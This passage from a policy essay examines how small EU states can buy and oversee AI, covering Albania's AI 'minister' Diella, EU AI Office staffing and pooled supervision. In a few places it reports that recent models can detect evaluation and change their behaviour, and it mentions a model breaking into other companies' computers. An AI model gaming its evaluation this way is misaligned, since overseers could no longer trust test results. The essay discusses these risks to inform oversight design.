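They warn against using such models to recommend suppliers, because a model trained on past contracts can treat established favouritism as normal. Governments may be tempted to use AI this way, and one has already given an AI system a formal role in public tenders.

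### Albania's AI minister

Albania is outside the EU and has about 2.4 million people. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his government as a minister and make public tenders free of corruption. Diella had started earlier that year as an assistant on the government's online services portal. The state's information technology agency, AKSHI, built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026).

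AKSHI, the agency that built the system for overseeing tenders, also buys much of the Albanian government's technology, so it was running large tenders itself. A year later it was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, is investigating AKSHI's former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, among others. In October 2026, Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reported that the case concerns several high-value purchases in which prosecutors suspect that the tender criteria favoured certain companies.

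Gazeta Jon's *Dosja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse Karçanaj and others, including the businessman Ergys Agasi, of belonging to a structured criminal group. The alleged offences across the case include unequal treatment of bidders, money laundering, violence against competitors and unlawful detention, but Gazeta Jon does not specify who is accused of which. For Karçanaj, Gazeta Shqip mentions only unequal treatment of bidders as part of such a group. Agasi's arrest, which Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) covered in late August, drew attention to allegations beyond procurement.

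The High Court replaced Karçanaj's house arrest with a milder measure after her lawyers appealed. In November 2026 she had to report to the judicial police twice a month and could not leave the country. She reported again on 17 November, according to Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026). None of these reports mentions a trial or a verdict, so the bid-rigging remains an allegation. *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement, but prosecutors have yet to prove embezzlement.

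The accusations are against people, not the software. But if the prosecutors are right about the criteria, impartial scoring by an AI system would not have prevented the rigging, just as an honest scorer could not help the rival company in the ministry's tender. An AI system might help more by comparing the criteria in thousands of tenders and flagging unusual ones. Somebody independent of the buyers would have to run it, because it would also check AKSHI's own tenders.

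This conflict of interest would remain even if the courts acquitted everyone. The case also depends on human investigators. Albania set up SPAK with American and EU support, and its prosecutors have so far acted against senior officials, as one would hope from a pocket of effectiveness.

### Two Estonian systems

Since 2020, Estonia's unemployment insurance fund has used an AI tool called OTT to estimate how likely a jobseeker is to find work, while counsellors decide what help to offer. The fund later learns who found work, so it can check the estimates. But accurate estimates would not show that the tool helps people find jobs sooner. To test that, the fund would have to compare similar jobseekers whose counsellors did and did not use it.

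In 2017, Estonia could repair its identity cards by updating them instead of replacing them because their flawed chip also supported a second type of key. The cards are not AI systems, but their repair shows the value of keeping an alternative available.

To recover, Estonia needed engineers who could manage the change, though they did not need to be able to design a chip. A buyer of AI could get similar protection by keeping its data and tests in a form that works with another supplier's model.

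### Safeguards that need few experts

**Standard clauses** let one team of lawyers and engineers write the difficult parts of a contract for every ministry. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission has published model clauses for AI contracts, with a lighter version for systems that are not high-risk. A right to inspect does little if nobody uses it, so the simplest clauses for a weak buyer are those that apply without a request. For example, a contract could require the seller to deliver the logs and a test report every three months or lose that quarter's payment. A finance clerk can check whether the report has arrived but can't judge its quality.

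There is some evidence that firm procurement rules help less capable governments. Bosio and colleagues compared procurement across countries and found that limits on officials' discretion went with better results only where the public sector had little capacity. In more capable administrations, such limits can stop good officials from using their judgement. The comparison covers procurement in general, so it doesn't show that any particular AI contract clause works.

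**Publishing contracts** lets rival companies and journalists check for favouritism, and costs the ministry almost nothing. There is better evidence for advertising tenders before the award. Decio Coviello and Mario Mariniello compared Italian public works tenders just above and below the value at which wider advertising became compulsory, and found that it attracted more bidders and lowered costs. Publication may help less in a very small state, where a losing company that depends on the next government contract has good reason not to complain. In the CV-ranking tender, publishing the final contract would have helped the rival only if the ministry had also published the criteria and scores.

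A ministry can limit its losses from a bad choice by using staged trials, in which it pays for a trial first and buys the full system only if the tool reaches a score the ministry set in advance. One evaluator could prepare the test files for several ministries that want similar tools. There is little direct evidence on whether staged trials improve AI purchases, but a ministry loses much less if a tool fails in a three-month trial than if it fails under a three-year contract.

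A trial can also become a way to bypass competition. If the ministry gives it to a friendly company without a tender, that company, like the acting managers in Portugal, will later compete for the full contract with experience nobody else has. The ministry can avoid this by opening the trial to competition and paying two companies to take the same test. This costs more, but it lets an inexpert buyer compare them directly and provides a second supplier who already knows the job.

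## Using expertise from outside the state

A small state that can't hire 20 AI specialists could hire a few and get the remaining expertise from the European Commission, other countries' regulators, consultants or an AI tool. This should suit a small administration, which may need an expert in biometric systems for only a few weeks a year. It is less clear that it helps a patronage-based administration, because someone inside the state still has to ask for help.

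### Evaluating large models

The case for borrowing expertise is strongest when a state needs to evaluate general-purpose models, because this takes a lot of computing power and access to models that companies keep on their own servers. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, adds that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, and that even full access to a model's internals doesn't solve this. Simpler systems are much easier to evaluate. Rost's example is COMPAS, software that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if given access.

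Estonia and Malta don't have to evaluate the largest models, because the AI Act gives that job to the AI Office. But a national authority may need information about the model inside a hiring tool. If it can't get that information despite making every appropriate effort, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

### What a national authority can ask for

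The Act offers national authorities several other kinds of help.

| Help | Who may ask | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Office investigates a company it supervises | A market surveillance authority, through its country's contact point | The Office, which can recover its costs from a company that broke the rules |
| Advice from the scientific panel | Any member state | Possibly the state, at the rate the Commission pays |
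| Tests by an EU testing centre | Market surveillance authorities, the AI board or the Commission | The EU budget may contribute |
| A joint investigation of high-risk systems that pose a serious risk in several countries | Market surveillance authorities or the Commission | Mainly the authorities taking part |

The panel has 60 independent experts who serve two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). It focuses on general-purpose AI, evaluation methods and cross-border market surveillance. It could therefore advise a Maltese inspector on testing a language model, but probably not on how Maltese employers read CVs.

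Suppose an expert charges €800 a day and a case takes 25 days, so each case costs €20,000. An authority with three such cases a year would pay €60,000, less than the €70,000 salary of a full-time evaluator. With four cases, hiring an evaluator would be cheaper, if the authority could find one. A permanent evaluator would also learn from each case and be there to use that knowledge in the next.

There seems to be no public example yet of a small state using any of this help. The lack of examples doesn't show that the help fails, because the Commission appointed the panel only in 2026 and the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027. Member states have at least begun to share their experience. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they discussed market surveillance and banned practices at the AI board's meeting in November 2026.

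Each member state must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lets several countries set one up together, with technical support from the Commission. Three small states could each contribute two engineers to a shared sandbox instead of each running its own with two.

### What moved to Brussels in 2026

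According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, the same regulation gave the AI Office exclusive powers from 2 August 2026 over most AI systems from companies that also make the underlying model, and over those in the largest online platforms and search engines.

For these systems, the Office can enter business premises, copy records, order companies to explain how a system works and impose fines. Companies must report serious incidents to the Office, which passes the information to the national authority. The Office is also responsible for any outside assessment that a high-risk system in these groups needs before sale, but it delegates the work to approved certification bodies, and the seller pays.

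This relieves a small state of some of its most technical cases. The state must still handle some of the most political ones, because national authorities supervise the ministries that use these systems. The national authority must also assist the Office if the Office needs a public authority's data for its investigation.

The change does give rejected applicants a way to bypass a timid national authority. An applicant who blames the tool's seller can complain to the AI Office, which can investigate without a request from the applicant's country. But if the tool is sound and the ministry misuses it, the applicant has to complain to the national authority.

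The European Union regulation also lets the Office appoint experts and investigators from national authorities, if those authorities agree, and ask an authority to investigate on its behalf. An Estonian evaluator might learn a great deal from three months on a large case in Brussels. But if she were one of two evaluators at home, her authority would lose half its evaluators while she was away.

### Has the AI Office enough people?

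The AI Office can lend only the expertise it has. Stan put its evaluation unit at 36 people in July 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a September New York Times report that put the AI safety unit at about 40. The difference may come from how staff were counted rather than from new hires, because the Commission had already claimed "over 40" before August. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández), which reports that earlier figure, the Commission also says that the Office has more than 140 staff in all and that most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds.

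The Commission is hiring. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported an expansion of 38 people in July. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* says the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together have 71 people and expect about 40 more posts during 2027. The 38 and the 40 may largely be the same posts. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* described an earlier plan to add 53 people to centralise enforcement and run an EU sandbox.

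Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to raise the enforcement team from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Starting from 40 at the end of 2026, the team would have to grow by about 41 per cent a year for four years, reaching 57 people by the end of 2027. The Commission's plan would keep up with that pace for one year, since the safety unit would have about 62 people if it got a proportionate share of the 40 new posts. But the Commission may struggle to fill them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that at least two of the Office's staff had left for the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025. That institute started with £100 million, more than twice the Office's €46.5 million.

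Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has asked for at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone, nearly three times their current staff. The 2026 regulation requires only that the Office have adequate resources, and leaves the amount to the EU's budget negotiations. The Greek tax authority is better protected because it has a guaranteed minimum budget.

If each of the 27 member states sent the Office one request a month, it would receive 324 a year. The regulation and compliance unit has roughly 31 people, so each would have to answer about ten a year on top of the unit's own cases.

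Small states' requests would also compete with urgent ones. The Office sent its first formal requests for information to makers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk reports that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. An official who has to choose between investigating a model that breaks into other companies' computers and investigating a hiring tool in one small country will probably choose the model.

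### Banks, medicines and airlines

Europe has pooled technical supervision before, and the arrangements differ in who does the work and who can start it.

| | Large banks | New medicines | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical work** | Joint teams of European Central Bank and national staff | National agencies working for the whole EU | The EU agency, after a transfer |
| **Final decision** | European Central Bank | European Commission | The EU agency |
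| **Is it optional for the state?** | No | No, for many kinds of new medicine | Yes |
| **Main source of money** | Fees from banks | Fees from drug companies | Fees from aviation companies |

Since November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the most important banks in the euro area, now a little over 110. It normally includes at least the three most important in each country, so it covers small states even if their banks are tiny by European standards. Officials from Malta or Latvia work in teams with foreigners, who are less likely to have personal ties to the directors of the banks they supervise. National authorities still supervise the other banks, but the ECB can take over supervision of any of them.

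The ECB depended on national staff from the start. The European Court of Auditors found in 2016 that national authorities supplied the great majority of the people who inspected large banks on site. Checks against money laundering also stayed national, which left a gap. ABLV was under the ECB's direct supervision when money-laundering allegations caused its collapse. The EU has since created an authority that will directly supervise up to 40 of the riskiest financial companies for money laundering from 2028. The AI Act could leave a similar gap at the ministries, which only national authorities supervise.

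A company with a new cancer drug sends one application to the European Medicines Agency. Two national agencies lead the assessment, a committee with members from every EU country gives its opinion, and the Commission decides for the whole EU. The leading agencies receive part of the company's fee. Since 2013, experts from several countries have been able to form one assessment team, so a small agency with one excellent toxicologist can contribute without covering every other field.

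One assessment therefore replaces 27, and a small agency can earn money and experience by specialising. The system is vulnerable because a few large agencies do much of the work. When the United Kingdom left the EU, the remaining countries had to take over more than 370 medicines for which British agencies had been a lead assessor. They managed, but 27 short-staffed AI authorities might find it much harder to replace a large one.

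AI authorities could copy this system for hiring tools. If a CV-ranking tool is sold in 15 countries, two authorities could test it and share the results with the other 13. Each country would then need to check only what differs locally, such as how the tool handles Estonian or Maltese.

Since 2018, an EU country has been able to ask the European Union Aviation Safety Agency to take over certification, oversight and enforcement for some or all of the companies and aircraft it is responsible for. If the agency accepts, it also takes over the legal responsibility. Companies that operate in several countries can ask as well. The best-known case is the airline Wizz Air, whose Hungarian company moved to the agency's oversight in 2020 and whose Maltese company began under an agency certificate in 2022. This case shows that such transfers can work for large, mobile companies, but it provides little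 evidence about whether governments want to give up control.

The AI Act has no comparable option. A small state can't hand supervision of its ministries to Brussels, however short of staff it is. Such an option would help a government that knows it lacks experts, but it would do little about one that prefers weak supervision, since that government would never ask. The banking rule is better for that case because the ECB can take over supervision of a bank without being asked.

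### Inspectors on contract

Cyprus's anti-corruption authority shows how an office can use outside experts. Politis' *Concerns Over Autonomy of Cyprus’ Anti-Corruption Authority* describes a pool of lawyers, accountants, engineers, doctors and IT specialists from which the authority picks inspectors for each case. Their pay depends on their expertise and the difficulty of the investigation. If a case involves current or former state officials, the authority often chooses foreigners because they are harder to accuse of bias.

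An AI authority could use the same method when it investigates a ministry. A Finnish evaluator would have no career in Nicosia to protect and no relatives in the governing party. She might need help reading CVs in Greek, but she could do the statistical analysis without it. Contracts also let a small state pay market rates for a few weeks without creating a permanent post that pays more than the minister earns.

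However, the Cypriot authority was short of the permanent staff who make such contracts useful. It had received more than 500 complaints but had fewer than ten employees, though its head said it needed about 25. Its only permanent employee was the office messenger. Outside inspectors can investigate a case, but the authority's own staff still have to read the complaints, decide which ones to send to an inspector, and follow up on the findings.

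The government then agreed to permanent posts but insisted that the Public Service Commission make the final choice of staff. Politis objects that the president and the parties choose the commission's members. The authority wanted to run its own examinations and interviews, which is reasonable because its staff handle confidential cases about powerful people. But a director who picks staff alone can hire friends, as the Kenyan clerks did.

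Contracts can also become favours. If an authority can freely pick each inspector, it can keep choosing one who reports no problems, which gives inspectors who want more contracts a reason to do the same. Drawing names by lot from the qualified people in the pool would reduce this risk. It wouldn't deal with conflicts of interest, which are common in AI because many independent evaluators also work for the companies they might have to inspect.

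### AI in place of staff

AI tools could make up for scarce staff more cheaply than consultants. A current model can write the code for a bias test, produce thousands of CVs that differ in one detail and summarise a seller's technical file in minutes. Small authorities benefit most. If AI cut the minimum team from 20 to 10, Malta would need about 18 per cent of its hypothetical 57 specialists instead of 35 per cent.

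Someone still has to check the tool. Suppose an authority receives technical files for 200 high-risk systems, and 20 of the files have serious faults. The tool flags 90 per cent of the faulty files and 10 per cent of the sound ones.

- It flags 18 faulty files and 18 sound ones, so officials read 36 files instead of 200.
- It misses two faulty files among the 164 it passes.
- If officials read 40 of those 164 at random, they have only a 43 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two.

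A better check is to plant faults. An evaluator could prepare 30 files with known faults and mix them with the real ones. If the tool finds 27 of them, its success rate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 74 to 97 per cent. The evaluator must know what a serious fault looks like, but she could prepare the files once and share them with other countries' authorities.

Planted faults don't remove every risk. If the reviewing tool and the hiring tool are built on the same model, both may treat the same biased ranking as normal. The company that supplies the reviewing tool may also be regulated by the authority, or may compete with the seller whose secrets the tool is given. An authority can reduce these risks by comparing the reviews produced by two companies' models, and by running a downloadable model on its own computers for confidential files.

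Rost expects disclosure to lose much of its value once an AI system games its own evaluation or becomes part of the process of governing AI. An authority that let one model judge another could face both problems. Rost offers this prediction as a hypothesis, based on six cases that only one analyst rated. Still, the risk is a good reason to let AI search for faults but have a person decide whether to close a case.

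### The minimum a state has to keep

The main objection to borrowing expertise is that a state needs some of its own to ask the right question and act on the answer. Nuclear regulators use the term *intelligent customer* for an organisation that can buy in technical work because it knows when it needs the work, can specify it and can judge the result. The AI Act in practice requires the same ability, because an authority must give well-founded reasons when it asks the AI Office to investigate a company.

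Suppose a woman over 50 complains that the CV-ranking tool at the ministry with 4,000 applicants rejected her because of her age and sex. According to the ministry's logs, the tool shortlisted eight of 400 women over 50, or 2 per cent, and 180 of the other 3,600 applicants, or 5 per cent. If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The gap is a good reason to ask an outside expert to test the tool, though it doesn't prove discrimination, since the groups may differ in qualifications.

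Now suppose the expert reports that, among equally qualified applicants, the gap is 1 percentage point, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5. An official who can't interpret this interval might close the case because the result "isn't significant", or suspend the tool because the gap is above zero. An official with more training would see that the test was too small to settle the matter and would ask for a larger one.

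But these tasks take far fewer people than a full agency. Anyone who has taken a decent university course in statistics can do the calculation about the 400 women. A core team might consist of two evaluators, an investigator and a lawyer. The two evaluators would be under 4 per cent of Malta's hypothetical specialists. If each independently has a 15 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, the authority would have about a 2 per cent chance of losing both that year.

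Rost gives some support to this reply. Rost argues that as AI systems become more capable than their overseers, the parts of oversight that require following a system's reasoning become especially hard, while intervening from outside is less affected. An authority may therefore be able to order a ministry to stop using a tool after a failed test, even if nobody there can explain why the tool ranked one applicant above another.

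AI agents could raise this minimum, however. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents require deep technical expertise, which governments already struggle to provide, and make it less clear which authority is responsible. If a ministry replaced its ranking tool with an agent that writes to applicants, interviews them and draws up the shortlist, two evaluators would have much more to test, and might first have to find out whether they or Brussels were responsible for the case.

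The reply also works better for a small state than for a patronage-based one. A minister who appoints all four members of a core team can control which questions reach the outside experts. He doesn't need to tamper with a report if he can keep it from being requested. As Marcelin notes, the panel supports national authorities at their request, so an authority that never asks gets no support.

A law could take that choice away from the minister's appointees. It could require the authority to send every credible complaint about a ministry to foreign experts it chooses by lot, and to publish their report with trade secrets removed. The four officials would still organise the work and carry out the decision, but they couldn't quietly ignore a complaint. Parliament would have to pass such a law, and the governing party might well vote against it.
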